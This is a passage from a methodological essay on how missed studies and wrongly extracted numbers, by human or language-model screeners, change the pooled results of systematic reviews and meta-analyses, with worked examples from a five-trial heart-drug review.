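Agreement between screeners has the same weakness. If two screeners each keep 20 of 8,000 records and have none in common, they disagree about 40 records but agree about the other 7,960, so their agreement is 99.5%.

Statisticians have different ways of correcting for agreement expected by chance. For these two screeners, the most familiar measure, Cohen's kappa, is about zero. A newer one, Gwet's AC1, is 0.995, because it counts hardly any of the agreement as chance when one answer is very common. Researchers who study screening often prefer AC1 because a few mistakes can sharply lower kappa when nearly every record is irrelevant, but in this example the low kappa is a valid warning.

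*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026) reports results for nine language models that screened 34,528 papers from 24 reviews. The models had an average accuracy of 0.87 and an average AC1 of 0.86, but they missed between 34% and 58% of the relevant papers. The original reviewers had included only 12% of the papers, so a program that rejected everything would have had an accuracy of 0.88.

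### How often people miss eligible studies

Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected four evaluations of how many eligible studies one person misses when screening titles and abstracts, covering 23 screenings by nine reviewers. The median share missed was 5%, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six more experienced reviewers and 13% for the other three. Someone auditing a single review can't rely much on the median, because they don't know where in the range that review's screener falls.

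A vague question seems to make the problem worse. In the evaluation with the 58% figure, the same two reviewers did best on the review with the narrowest question, which covered one population, one intervention and one pathogen.

*Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* (Waffenschmidt, Sieben and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test in which three people independently screened the results of each of 11 searches for German health technology assessments. Across the 33 screenings, the median share of studies missed was 0%, but the highest was 100%. Some searches had only one eligible study, so a single mistake could mean missing everything. Individual screeners missed 29 studies, but the project teams found 24 of them through other sources such as trial registries and reference lists.

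In this test, the most experienced group wrongly excluded 2.2 times as many studies as the group with average experience, after adjustment for group size, and nobody investigated why. Given the opposite result in 2019, an auditor should not treat a screener's experience as a substitute for checking the work.

An often-quoted 2020 estimate by Wang and colleagues is that people misclassify about 10.8% of abstracts when compared with the later decision on the full text. This figure is not comparable with the 5% median, because it counts irrelevant records kept as well as eligible ones lost. A preprint, *Updated Approach to Error Rates in Systematic Review Screening*, extends the method to AI screening and to the full-text stage. It reports an error rate of 3.5% overall and 1.1% for AI-assisted screening, but the confidence interval for the AI-assisted rate, 0% to 9.4%, is too wide to show an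 improvement on people. The rate for false exclusions is 10.9%, about three times the overall rate. A low overall error rate can therefore accompany a much higher rate of false exclusions, which are the most damaging mistakes, though the amount of damage depends on which studies are lost.

### Screening and extraction by AI

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of missed studies. Huotala and colleagues compared seven older models with eight newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a 5% sample of their data. The older models missed 49% of the relevant papers on average, and the newer ones missed 59%. The newer models were more selective, so a larger share of the papers they kept was relevant.

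The share of relevant papers missed depended more on the review than on the model. On the full data, it ranged from 18% in the easiest review to 85% in the hardest. Some of this may be due to the criteria, a few of which depended on facts that rarely appear in an abstract, such as the year of publication. When the researchers rewrote the criteria for seven troublesome reviews, the share missed fell only from 88% to 83%.

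AI screening does not have to lose half the evidence. Zabaleta and Lin reached a recall of about 93% with openly available models by setting the combination of models to keep a record on relatively few votes. People then had to re-read the 4,165 records it kept, fewer than half of which were eligible, but they still avoided reading about 90% of the full set.

Performance also depends on how people feed records to the model. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared two human screenings and seven AI screenings of the same 1,131 records. The records came from a scoping review of research on the social meaning of gaze, where eligibility is often a matter of interpretation. GPT-5.4 found 83% of the known eligible records when it received them in files of about 100, which matched the human screenings,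 but only 67% when it received all 1,131 at once.

In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) isolated this effect more carefully. They took 6,642 records from five of the software engineering reviews and had two models judge each record alone and again in a batch of 20. Depending on the review, 5.6% to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions flipped, as did 1.3% to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's.

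Some of those flips could be random variation, because the researchers did not repeat identical requests. Random variation is unlikely to explain many of Llama's flips, since adding a sentence about how common eligible papers were to its batch prompt changed none of its 6,642 decisions. The experiment shows that reading a record in a batch can change the decision. It does not show whether the choice of neighbouring records matters, because the researchers kept the same batches throughout.

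In one review, giving Llama records in batches instead of one at a time raised its overall score from 0.37 to 0.46. But batching also switched 101 papers from excluded to included, and only 29 of those changes were correct. So if a team screened in batches and an auditor tests the model on single records, the test may not reflect the team's screening.

Zabaleta and Lin tested 22 open models on extracting data from 888 papers. The best score for the year of publication was 0.97. For a paper's computational approach, which often needs several labels, the best overlap with the human labels was 0.37. The models did worse still on open-ended items, where the best model recovered 30% of the evaluation results and 25% of the limitations that people had recorded.

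The researchers also ran one model through the whole sequence from screening to extraction. It got every field right for 4 of the 33 papers that reached the last stage. These scores show that a checker can infer little about one field from a high score on another. They don't apply directly to extracting numbers for a meta-analysis, because event counts in a drug trial are less open to interpretation than a paper's limitations.

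### Checkers who make the same mistakes

If two screeners each miss 17% of eligible records and their mistakes are independent, about 3% will be missed by both. That figure rises to 17% if they always make the same mistakes, because the second screener then catches none of the records the first one missed.

Figalová and colleagues provide data on both situations. Their review lead screened all 1,131 records, and four trained student assistants split the same records. The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 twice with identical instructions. The lead, the assistants together, and each GPT-5.4 run found between 82% and 83% of the 316 records that the researchers later confirmed as eligible.

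| | Review lead and assistants | Two identical GPT-5.4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 1,131 records | 73% | 92% |
| Eligible records both found | 212 | 247 |
| Eligible records only one found | 98 | 29 |
| Eligible records both missed | 6 | 40 |
| Both missed, if mistakes were independent | about 10 | about 9 |

The two GPT-5.4 runs agreed with each other more than the people did, but together they found only 87% of the eligible records, while the people together found 98%. The second run mainly helped by correcting random variation in the first. It could not correct a tendency to misjudge certain kinds of record, because it had the same tendency. The people found more of the eligible records but passed on more records for full reading, 647 compared with 548 for the two runs.

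Overlap between the screenings can also mislead a team about how many eligible records both missed. The team could estimate this number the way one estimates how many animals live in a forest, by catching and marking some, then seeing what share of a second catch is marked. The second GPT-5.4 run found 247 of the 261 eligible records that the first had found, which suggests that the second run's recall was 95%. On that basis, the team would estimate that both runs had missed only one record, when both had missed at least 40. The method works tolerably for the human pair, where it predicts that both missed about 11 records and 6 are known.

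Pairs work better when the two screeners differ. The review lead and the first GPT-5.4 run together found 97% of the eligible records, with almost the same amount of full-text reading as the human pair. The assistants and GPT-5.4 found 94%. Two different models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, found 93%, but they kept nearly three quarters of all the records.

One person can reach high agreement by screening the same records twice. Zabaleta and Lin re-screened 250 of their records after 8 to 12 weeks and made the same decision on 99.6% of them. This shows that the labelling was consistent, but a person who has misunderstood a criterion will probably misunderstand it again two months later. Zabaleta and Lin acknowledge that the test does not replace an independent second judge.

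Shared mistakes also affect the reference sets that researchers use to measure recall. Figalová and colleagues determined which records were eligible by reading full texts, but only for records that at least one of four screenings had kept. Those screenings, by the review lead, the assistants, the first GPT-5.4 run and one Gemini 3 run, were themselves under test. All four had rejected another 209 records, so nobody read those in full. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209, and when the researchers looked again at the abstracts, they could not confidently exclude two of them.

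Every recall figure in the study is therefore a share of the eligible records that somebody noticed. If the unread records included 30 more eligible ones, the review lead's recall would fall from 83% to 76%. This measure also slightly favors the human pair, because both human screenings helped to choose which records would be read, while only one of the two GPT-5.4 runs did. The difference between 6 and 40 is probably too large for this bias to explain fully.

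The studies of human screening have the same problem. In most of the evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected in 2019, the reference was the joint decision of two screeners, one of whom was being tested. In their 2023 test, the reference came from studies that the three screeners had selected. Neither approach would count a study as missed if every screener overlooked it, so the true miss rates are probably somewhat higher than the published ones.

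### People checking AI output

The value of checking an AI system's work depends largely on which part people check. In Zabaleta and Lin's review, people reread all 4,165 records that the models had kept but only 500 of the 36,816 that they had excluded. This is a sensible use of time, and it removes nearly all the irrelevant records. But it does very little to recover eligible records that the models wrongly excluded, so the recall of the final list depends almost entirely on the models.

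Extraction has a similar imbalance. Among the models that Zabaleta and Lin tested, the one that was most precise on evaluation results extracted relatively few of them, although the source papers supported 92% of its statements. A person who compared each statement with the paper would approve almost all of them, but the comparison would not reveal the results that the model had left out. To find those, the person would have to read the paper as if extracting from scratch, which would take up most of the time that the model saved.

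A person who sees the model's answer first may also judge less independently. The good results from pairing people with GPT-5.4 came from people who had finished screening before the model started. Those results do not show how many of the model's wrong exclusions the same people would have caught if asked to approve a list of its decisions.

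## How missed studies change the result

A screening stage can pass its check even when eligible studies have been excluded. The premise about tolerance is that such errors barely change the result. Researchers can test this premise for search and screening by removing studies from a finished review, pooling the rest and comparing the new result with the original.

### Losing one study

In the common-effect model, the effect of losing a trial follows from the formula for the pooled estimate. Let W be the total weight of all the trials and θ their pooled estimate, so that the weighted results add up to W × θ. Losing trial j takes Wⱼ × Yⱼ off that sum and Wⱼ off the total weight:

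estimate without trial j = (W × θ − Wⱼ × Yⱼ) / (W − Wⱼ)

Subtracting θ gives the shift:

shift = Wⱼ × (θ − Yⱼ) / (W − Wⱼ)

A lost trial therefore moves the estimate far only if it has a lot of weight and its result is some way from the average. Its loss also widens the confidence interval, by a factor of √(W / (W − Wⱼ)), whatever its result was. For the five heart-drug trials, this gives:

| Trial lost | Share of weight | Shift | New log risk ratio | New 95% interval | Includes no effect? |
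|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | -0.161 | -0.296 to -0.025 | No |
| A | 12% | +0.033 | -0.128 | -0.273 to +0.016 | Yes |
| B | 8% | +0.012 | -0.149 | -0.290 to -0.008 | No |
| C | 48% | -0.010 | -0.171 | -0.358 to +0.017 | Yes |
| D | 2% | 0.000 | -0.161 | -0.298 to -0.024 | No |
| E | 31% | -0.049 | -0.210 | -0.372 to -0.047 | No |

Recall is 80% whichever of the five trials is missed, but the effect on the result differs. Losing trial D makes no difference that a doctor would notice. Losing trial A pulls the estimate towards zero, and the interval then includes the value for no effect. Losing trial C hardly moves the estimate, because its result is so close to the average, but the interval becomes 38% wider and also includes the value for no effect. Without trial E, the review would still report a benefit, but it would put the reduction in risk at 19% instead of the 15% found with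 all five trials.

### Losing several studies

When a team misses several studies, the shift depends on how the missed ones differ as a group from the ones it found:

shift = share of total weight missed × (average result of found studies − average result of missed studies)

If the team misses studies at random, its estimate differs only by chance from the full estimate, which uses every study. For trials of equal size that all estimate the same effect, the typical shift is √((1 − r) / r) standard errors of the full estimate, where r is the recall. That is 0.23 standard errors at 95% recall, 0.65 at 70% and 1 at 50%. The standard error shrinks with more trials, so at 70% recall the typical shift in a review of 100 trials is about a third of that in a review of 10.

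Having more trials does not reduce the bias if a trial's result affects whether the team finds it. Suppose the trials a team finds have an average effect of -0.16 and the ones it misses average zero. If the missed trials would carry 30% of the total weight, the estimate is off by 0.048, however many trials there are. A larger review would have a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong estimate.

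### Removing studies by simulation

*Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (Norman, Leeflang and colleagues, 2019) used 48 Cochrane reviews of medical tests to examine what happens when reviewers stop screening early. Such reviews pool estimates of a test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative). Software ranked the records by likely relevance and updated the ranking as simulated screeners made decisions. Each time the screeners found an eligible study, the researchers recalculated the pooled sensitivity and specificity.

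Screening stopped when the latest studies had moved the estimate by less than one percentage point on average, when the screeners had found 15 eligible studies, or when they had read 1,000 records without finding another. For the largest meta-analysis in each review, stopping this way saved 71% of the screening on average. Although screening found only 70% of the relevant studies, the pooled figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points from those based on all the studies. When Norman and colleagues had earlier tried to reproduce the reviews' published figures from the same studies, their results were off by about 2 percentage points.

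The average hides some large errors. Even with a cautious stopping rule and at least 20 studies to find, an individual meta-analysis could be off by as much as 8 points. The last study found could still change the result by up to 16 points in meta-analyses of at least five studies, 4 points with at least 10, 2 points with at least 20, and 1 point with at least 50. Most of the meta-analyses had too few studies for their results to settle to within 2 points.

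The ranking software is now outdated. It was a simple statistical model of the words in titles and abstracts, and its method had led research competitions in 2017 and 2018. The effect of a missed study on a pooled figure does not depend on the software, but a different tool may miss different studies.

In *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023), Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues removed publications at random from 32 Cochrane reviews of treatments. The reviews reported 824 outcomes in total, each a pooled result for something like deaths or side effects. The researchers repeated each removal 20 times and averaged the counts.

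| Publications removed from each review | Average share of studies kept | Outcomes with any numerical change | Of these, impossible to calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 38 | 7 |
| 5 | 68% | 200 | 80 |
| 10 | 53% | 328 | 148 |
| 20 | 37% | 483 | 294 |

Removing one publication per review lost 8% of the publications but only 3% of the studies, because a study can be found through any one of its publications. With five publications removed, 76% of the outcomes stayed exactly the same.

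At nearly the same recall, Norman and colleagues found an average error of 1.3 points, while Kusa and colleagues found that a quarter of the outcomes had changed. Much of this difference comes from what they counted. Norman and colleagues looked at the largest meta-analysis in each review, and only if it had at least three studies. Kusa and colleagues counted every outcome, about half of which rested on one or two studies. They also counted any numerical difference beyond rounding as a change, so a risk ratio that went from 0.850 to 0.851 would count.

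Kusa and colleagues proposed five measures to separate trivial changes from serious ones: the relative size of the change, how far the new estimate lies outside the original confidence interval, whether it is too high or too low, whether its sign has changed, and whether it can still be calculated. Most of the change in their simulation came from outcomes that could no longer be calculated. With five publications removed, the average relative change was 10%, but they scored each of these outcomes as a 100% change, and the 80 of them account for 9.7 of the 10 points. The other outcomes changed by less than 1% on average. Similarly, 88 outcomes no longer had their original sign, but that count includes the 80 with no result, so only about 8 reversed, or 1% of the total.

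Randomly removing studies therefore left most results either almost unchanged or missing. A missing result does less harm than a wrong one if the team says that it has no evidence on the outcome, but more harm if the team doesn't mention the outcome and readers conclude that nobody has studied the question.

Kusa and colleagues also used their measures to rescore screening tools from around 2019. When they ranked the tools by how much each changed the reviews' results, only the best tool kept the rank it had under a conventional measure based on relevance. But they advised against training tools to minimise this change, because the final result is known only when the review is finished, and a tool might learn biases in the data.

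### Shortened searches

Real searches do not miss studies at random. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, repeated the searches of 60 Cochrane reviews in 14 shortened versions. These used one, two or three of the main medical databases (MEDLINE, Embase and CENTRAL), with or without checking the reference lists of the studies found. When a shortened search missed a study, the researchers recalculated the results and asked the review's original authors whether they would change their conclusions.

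According to Kusa and colleagues' summary of the study, searching two databases, or one database and reference lists, led to the opposite conclusion in 2% of reviews (interval 0% to 9%). Less drastic changes were much more common. Norman and colleagues cite the same study as finding changed conclusions in 36% of reviews, and in 11% of those with at least ten studies. The usual change was a loss of confidence in the conclusion. The people making these judgements had already published a conclusion, so they may have been reluctant to give it up.

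For 47 of the same reviews, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020), in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect estimates*, compared the numbers themselves. They chose one meta-analysis from each review, with a median of six trials. Depending on the search, they found:

| Effect of the shortened search | Share of the 47 meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Identical result | 34% to 79% |
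| Different estimate, same direction and same statistical significance | 13% to 51% |
| Same direction, significance gained or lost | 2% to 6% |
| Opposite direction | 4% to 9% |
| Impossible to calculate | 2% to 4% |

None of the results that changed direction was statistically significant, so no search turned a clear benefit into a clear harm. The share of meta-analyses whose significance changed, 2% to 6%, looks small partly because only 13 of the 47 had a significant result to begin with. The upper figure is three meta-analyses, which would be nearly a quarter of the 13 if all three had lost significance.

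In three quarters of the meta-analyses, no shortened search changed the odds ratio (a measure similar to the risk ratio) by a factor of more than 1.07. In one, the odds ratio changed by a factor of up to 2.39. None of the shortened searches could find two of its five trials, which were unpublished data from the manufacturer and held 82.5% of the weight.

Two earlier studies had reached mostly reassuring results with a quicker method. One was a simulation on more than 2,500 Cochrane reviews, and the other was Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues' *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* (2016), which used 129 reviews. As Ewald and colleagues point out, both relied on the assumption that a search finds every eligible study in a database. A real search can miss a study whose record uses different keywords from the search.

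### Studies lost by a single screener

Pham, Waddell and colleagues (2016), in *Implications of applying methodological shortcuts to expedite systematic reviews*, examined how single screening affected three reviews about bacteria in meat processing. Two reviewers each screened the titles and abstracts for all three. One of them, Reviewer B, missed 11 of the 19 eligible studies in the review of hazard-control programmes in slaughterhouses.

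| Review | Studies kept by A | Meta-analyses affected | Studies kept by B | Meta-analyses affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilling chickens | 18 of 18 | 0 of 7 | 15 of 18 | 3 of 7 |
| Treating beef carcasses | 34 of 36 | 1 of 18 | 29 of 36 | 4 of 18 |
| Hazard-control programmes | 17 of 19 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| All three | 69 of 73 | 4 of 30 | 52 of 73 | 12 of 30 |

Reviewer A missed two studies in each of the last two reviews. This affected 1 of 18 meta-analyses in one review and 3 of 5 in the other. The difference depends on which meta-analyses would have included the missed studies' data, and the recall figures (94% and 89%) do not show that.

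Pham and colleagues also tested other shortcuts, such as searching a single database. Across all of them, 39 of 143 meta-analyses were affected, meaning only that they lost some of their data. Fourteen of the 39 became impossible because fewer than two studies remained. Most of the others still showed an effect in the same direction, but with a wider interval.

Waffenschmidt and colleagues' 2019 review of single screening had evidence on how missed studies affected the findings for seven screenings. In four, all by experienced reviewers, the missed studies had little or no effect on the meta-analyses. The effect was larger in the other three. In a later test on German assessments, Waffenschmidt and colleagues checked the five missed studies that no other source had recovered. Losing them changed no overall conclusion. Four came from a search with 34 eligible studies and one from a search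 with 20, so plenty of evidence remained in both cases.

The effects of shortcuts at two stages can add up. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* describes nine rapid reviews, three on each of three topics that Cochrane had already reviewed. Seven supported the same conclusion as the corresponding Cochrane review. The other two, both on the public health topic, contained too little information to support any conclusion.

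A strong and consistent effect can survive the loss of more studies. Boulos, Ogilvie and Hayden (2021), in *Search methods for prognostic factor systematic reviews*, examined a Cochrane review of whether people with back pain who expect to recover do better. The review's main database search missed 23 of 58 eligible studies, which the review team found by other means, such as reading reference lists. Without those 23, the unadjusted meta-analysis on returning to work would have shrunk from ten studies to three and from 4,528 people to 525. The odds ratio would have changed from 4.11 (3.46 to 4.89) to 4.38 (2.48 to 7.74), which is still a strong association. Boulos and colleagues warned that most reviews have less clear-cut evidence, so such a loss would probably affect their results more.

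### When losses depend on results

Most of the evidence that missed studies do little harm comes from cases where the losses were random, or nearly so. Kusa and colleagues made them random in their simulation. To check whether their software favoured studies with particular results, Norman and colleagues screened the records both in the software's ranked order and in random order. When they stopped at 20 eligible studies, the average error was 2.3 points with the ranking and 2.2 with random order. Reaching 20 studies took 5% of the records with the ranking and 57% without it. So the software found studies sooner without picking an unrepresentative set. A team that uses a language model cannot assume the same, because the model may miss studies for other reasons.

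Ewald and colleagues found no consistent bias in the shortened searches either. Across the 47 meta-analyses, the estimates were about as likely to rise as to fall. This is reassuring about reviews in general but less so about any single review, because shortened searches that exaggerated one drug's benefit and understated another's would look unbiased on average.

In some known cases, the missed studies differ from the rest. Norman and colleagues cite work by Sampson and colleagues on trials listed in Embase but not in PubMed, a free database that includes MEDLINE. Those trials reported consistently smaller effects but were too few to visibly change most pooled results. Unpublished studies are a more serious problem, because even careful screening cannot recover them.

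Losing studies that disagree with the others can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Losing a study always widens the interval in a common-effect model, but it may narrow the interval in a random-effects model, because removing a discordant study lowers the estimated variation between studies. Boulos and colleagues' data seem to contain an example. The adjusted odds ratio for returning to work was 2.43 (1.64 to 3.62) from twelve studies. A broader database search used alone would have found ten of the twelve, giving a higher estimate with a narrower interval, 2.72 (2.05 to 3.60).

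Pham and colleagues report a more extreme case. The review of beef carcasses had pooled trials of spray chilling, which cools the meat with water, and found an odds ratio for contamination of 5.2. The interval ran from 0.13 to 214, so the trials did not show whether spray chilling helped or harmed. A search of one database found only one of the trials, with an odds ratio of 0.10 (0.06 to 0.17). A team that relied on this search would have seen strong evidence that spray chilling works, and could not have learned from that one trial that others had different results.

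### The 95% recall target

Developers of screening software have long aimed for a recall of 95%. Norman and colleagues observed that much of the research assumed this level was necessary and sufficient to leave a review unchanged. They knew of no earlier test of this assumption.

They concluded that 95% recall was not necessary. Some estimates stayed within 2 points of their final values when recall was as low as 30%, because enough studies had already been found. They did find 95% sufficient if the ranking was unbiased. At that level the average error was 0.1 points with the ranking and 0.2 in random order. Kusa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their own simulation, in which 38 outcomes changed even though 97% of studies were retained. The two findings are compatible, because an error of 0.1 points is a change by Kusa and colleagues' strict measure.

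The 0.1 figure comes from only 41 of the 400 meta-analyses that Norman and colleagues simulated, and 41 is also the number that had at least 20 studies. In a meta-analysis with fewer than 20, missing even one study brings recall below 95%, so meeting the target requires finding every study. The typical meta-analysis in Ewald and colleagues' sample had six trials. For most reviews of that size, reviewers can't use the 95% target to judge which losses would be tolerable.

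In larger reviews, a 95% recall target limits the share of studies missed but not the share of weight those studies carry in the pooled result. A team could find 19 of 20 trials and miss the one that carries half the weight. The missed studies could also all have results in the same direction. A team cannot tell during the review whether it has reached the target.

Norman and colleagues suggested setting a target for the result instead. The protocol would state how much error in the estimate is acceptable, and the team would track how far each new study moves the estimate. They advised continuing until the team had at least 15 studies and the recent movements averaged less than half the acceptable error. This rule suits large reviews. With a threshold of 2 points, the average movement fell low enough in only 91 of the 400 meta-analyses, mainly because the others had too few studies. The movements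 were also an imperfect guide to the remaining error, as their average size over the last few studies had a correlation of about 0.6 with it.

Another weakness is that the movements reflect only the studies the team has found. An auditor can partly make up for this by calculating what result and weight a missed study would need to overturn the conclusion. In the heart-drug review, a missed trial that showed no effect would need a weight of about 85, somewhat less than trial C's, to make the pooled interval include zero. A missed trial in which the drug raised the risk by 16% would need a weight of only about 25, the same as trial A's.

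The auditor then has to judge whether the search could have missed a trial of that size. Large trials are often easier to find, but not by much. In Ewald and colleagues' study, the trials that a MEDLINE search missed had a median of 100 participants, compared with 135 for those it found. There was no clear difference for Embase.

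## How wrong numbers change the result

A trial that screeners miss is left out of the average, but a trial with wrongly extracted numbers stays in and can move the pooled estimate to a value that omitting a trial would not produce. The tolerance premise therefore needs its own test for extraction and pooling. The effect of an error depends largely on whether the wrong number is the trial's result or the standard error that determines the trial's weight.

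### Errors in a trial's result

Suppose an extractor records the log risk ratio of trial j as Yⱼ + e instead of Yⱼ. In the common-effect model, this adds Wⱼ × e to the sum of the weighted results and leaves the total weight W unchanged. The pooled estimate therefore moves by the error times the trial's share of the weight:

shift = (Wⱼ / W) × e

This is why swapping the groups in trial D, which has 2% of the weight in the heart-drug review, moved the pooled estimate by only 0.006. Trial A has 12% of the weight, and the same mistake there changes its log risk ratio by 0.80. That moves the pooled estimate from -0.161 to -0.065, and its interval, which keeps the same width, now includes zero.

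An auditor can also use the formula in reverse to find how large an error in each trial would have to be to change the conclusion. In trial C, which has nearly half the weight, an error of 0.053 would bring the upper end of the pooled interval to zero. An error of that size changes a risk ratio of 0.86 to 0.91. In trial D, the error would have to be about 1.3, which most people would notice because it changes a risk ratio of 0.86 to 3.2.

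In *Editorial Comment on Firth et al. (2019)*, Kop and Chapman discuss a meta-analysis whose authors had published a corrected version. They point out that weighting by precision reduces the noise from small studies, and that no statistical method can fix an unnoticed data-entry error. But precision weighting limits the effect of an error only if the weight itself is correct.

### Errors in a standard error

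A wrong standard error gives a trial the wrong weight. If the recorded weight differs from the correct one by ΔW, the shift is:

shift = ΔW × (Yⱼ − θ) / (W + ΔW)

A trial's weight in the pooled estimate is one over its squared standard error, so recording the standard error at a quarter of its true size multiplies the weight by 16.

| Error | That trial's share of weight | Pooled log risk ratio | 95% interval |
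|---|---|---|---|
| None | | -0.161 | -0.296 to -0.025 |
| Groups swapped in trial D | 2% | -0.155 | -0.291 to -0.019 |
| Groups swapped in trial A | 12% | -0.065 | -0.201 to +0.071 |
| Trial A's standard error recorded as 0.05, not 0.20 | 68% | -0.314 | -0.395 to -0.233 |
| Trial A's standard error recorded as 0.80, not 0.20 | 1% | -0.131 | -0.274 to +0.013 |
| Trial D's standard error recorded as 0.05, not 0.50 | 66% | -0.154 | -0.233 to -0.074 |

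With its standard error recorded as 0.05, trial A outweighs the other four trials combined. The review would report that the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 27% instead of 15%, with an interval 40% narrower than the correct one. A standard error that is too small can therefore both move the estimate and make the review look more certain, whereas a wrong result in this model only moves the estimate.

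Recording too small a standard error can move the pooled estimate toward the trial's own result, but not past it. Recording too large a standard error is usually less serious, because at worst it removes the trial from the average. For example, recording trial A's standard error as 0.80 has nearly the same effect as leaving the trial out.

An auditor looking for swapped groups could safely leave trial D until last. But a misplaced decimal point in its standard error gives it two thirds of the weight. The estimate hardly changes, because trial D's result is close to the average, but the upper end of the interval moves from -0.025 to -0.074, so a result that had only just excluded zero now looks secure. A trial's recorded weight is therefore a poor guide to whether its standard error needs checking. Comparing each standard error with the size of the trial is better, because a trial with few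 heart attacks cannot have a very small standard error.

A random-effects model gives partial protection against wrong numbers. With trial A's standard error at 0.05, the trials differ by more than chance would explain, so the simplest version of the model adds variation to all of them. This reduces trial A's share of the weight from 68% to 36% and gives an estimate of -0.232, roughly halfway between the correct figure and the wrong one. Trial D's result agrees with the others, so the model adds no variation and does not correct the false weight caused by the decimal point error.

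Mistakes in the pooling step affect every trial at once. If someone writes their own formula and forgets to square the standard errors, the estimate for the five trials changes only from -0.161 to -0.186, but the interval widens to -0.550 to +0.178 and the finding of a benefit disappears. Anyone with the extraction table can catch this mistake in a few minutes by pooling the numbers again, but to catch a wrong entry in the table they have to go back to the trial report.

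### Confusing the standard error with the standard deviation

In many trials, such as those measuring blood pressure, the result is a difference between two averages. Trial reports may give the standard deviation, which describes how much individual patients differ, or the standard error of the average, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. The names are easy to confuse. In discussing a meta-analysis that mixed the two up, *standard deviation standard error whatever* (2020) points out that a standard error is itself a standard deviation, that of an estimate over repeated samples.

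Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation does the most harm when reviewers calculate a standardized mean difference. They use this measure when trials report the same kind of outcome on different scales, such as two depression questionnaires. They divide the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, which puts every trial in the same units. Dividing by the standard error instead makes the result too large by a factor of √n, where n is the number of patients in each group.

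Suppose a trial with 100 patients in each group finds a difference of 3 points, and the standard deviation is 15. The standardized mean difference is 3/15, or 0.20. The standard error of each group's average is 1.5. An extractor who mistakes this for the standard deviation gets 3/1.5, or 2.0. The trial still keeps about two thirds of its proper weight, because the weight of a standardized mean difference depends mainly on the number of patients.

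If the review has four other trials of the same size, each with a correct result of 0.20, this one mistake raises the common-effect estimate from 0.20 to 0.46. The new interval, 0.33 to 0.59, doesn't contain the correct value. A random-effects model gives a worse estimate, 0.55, because it weights the five trials nearly equally. Its interval, -0.07 to 1.17, is wide enough to include zero, so the review would no longer report an effect.

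A checker who knows the subject would probably question a standardized mean difference as large as 2.0. But with 16 patients in each group, the same mistake only multiplies the result by four, to 0.80, which would look like a believable success.

If all the trials used one scale, the reviewers could pool the plain difference of 3 points, which the confusion would not change. But the trial's standard error would be too small by a factor of √n and its weight too large by a factor of n, so a trial with 100 patients per group would get 100 times the weight it should. The measure specified in the protocol therefore determines whether the same mistake greatly distorts the trial's result or its weight.

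Hopkins (2018), in *Improving Meta-analyses in Sport and Exercise Science*, found this mistake in a published meta-analysis of iron supplements. The effect seemed to vary widely between trials. After checking some of the original papers, Hopkins concluded that much of the variation must have come from standardizing some of the results with standard errors. A reader of that meta-analysis might have looked for biological reasons why iron helps some people more than others.

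### Following errors through to the pooled estimate

Researchers have tested how often mistakes like these change published reviews by extracting the data again. In 2007 Gøtzsche and colleagues re-extracted data from two randomly chosen trials in each of 27 meta-analyses of standardized mean differences. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017) report in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* that 63% of the meta-analyses had an error of more than 0.1 in at least one of the two trials. Gøtzsche and colleagues recalculated ten of the faulty meta-analyses in full, and in seven the pooled estimate was also wrong by more than 0.1.

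That 70% applies to meta-analyses already known to contain a serious error. The seven are 26% of all 27, and the true share could be higher because this count leaves out faulty meta-analyses outside the ten. An error of 0.1 is large enough to matter, since researchers often call a standardized mean difference of 0.2 small, and 0.1 is half of that.

Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020) did a larger test of the same kind in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*. They spent more than 500 hours trying to recompute 500 effect sizes, drawn from 33 meta-analyses published in 2011 and 2012, from the original studies. Their figure differed from the published one in 114 cases, and 31 of those differences were large. They then pooled the sampled effect sizes from each meta-analysis twice, once with the published figures and once with their own.

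Correcting the wrong effect sizes noticeably changed the pooled estimate in 9 of the 33 meta-analyses, and all nine changes were small (about 0.05 to 0.15 in standardized mean difference). The confidence interval changed in 13. No pooled effect gained or lost statistical significance. In one of the worse cases, three of eleven effect sizes were badly wrong, and correcting them reduced the pooled effect from 0.35 to 0.23. The confidence interval included zero before and after the correction.

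Maassen and colleagues made two decisions that favoured the original authors. In 54 cases, a study didn't give enough information to recompute an effect size, so they copied the published figure. In another 96, they couldn't tell which of several results the original authors had used, so they took the one closest to the published figure. They acknowledged that choosing at random among the candidates could have given very different results. Leaving out the 54 copied figures made the discrepancies larger but still didn't change the statistical significance of any pooled effect.

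They also estimated the probability that every effect size in a meta-analysis can be reproduced. Under what they called strong assumptions, it is 17% with five effect sizes and 8% with ten. By this estimate, a fully reproducible table is rare, as expected when each number in it could be wrong, but the pooled results were mostly close to the published ones.

The largest check comes from biology. In *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025) examined 41 meta-analyses about sexual signals, such as the bright plumage and song that animals use to attract mates. They re-extracted 5,703 effect sizes from 246 of the original studies without looking at which figures the meta-analyses had taken from them. In 16 of the 30 meta-analyses with enough matching data, the published effect sizes differed systematically from the new ones. The meta-analyses also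 omitted an average of 16% of the relevant effect sizes in the studies they used, and at least 10% of the relevant studies.

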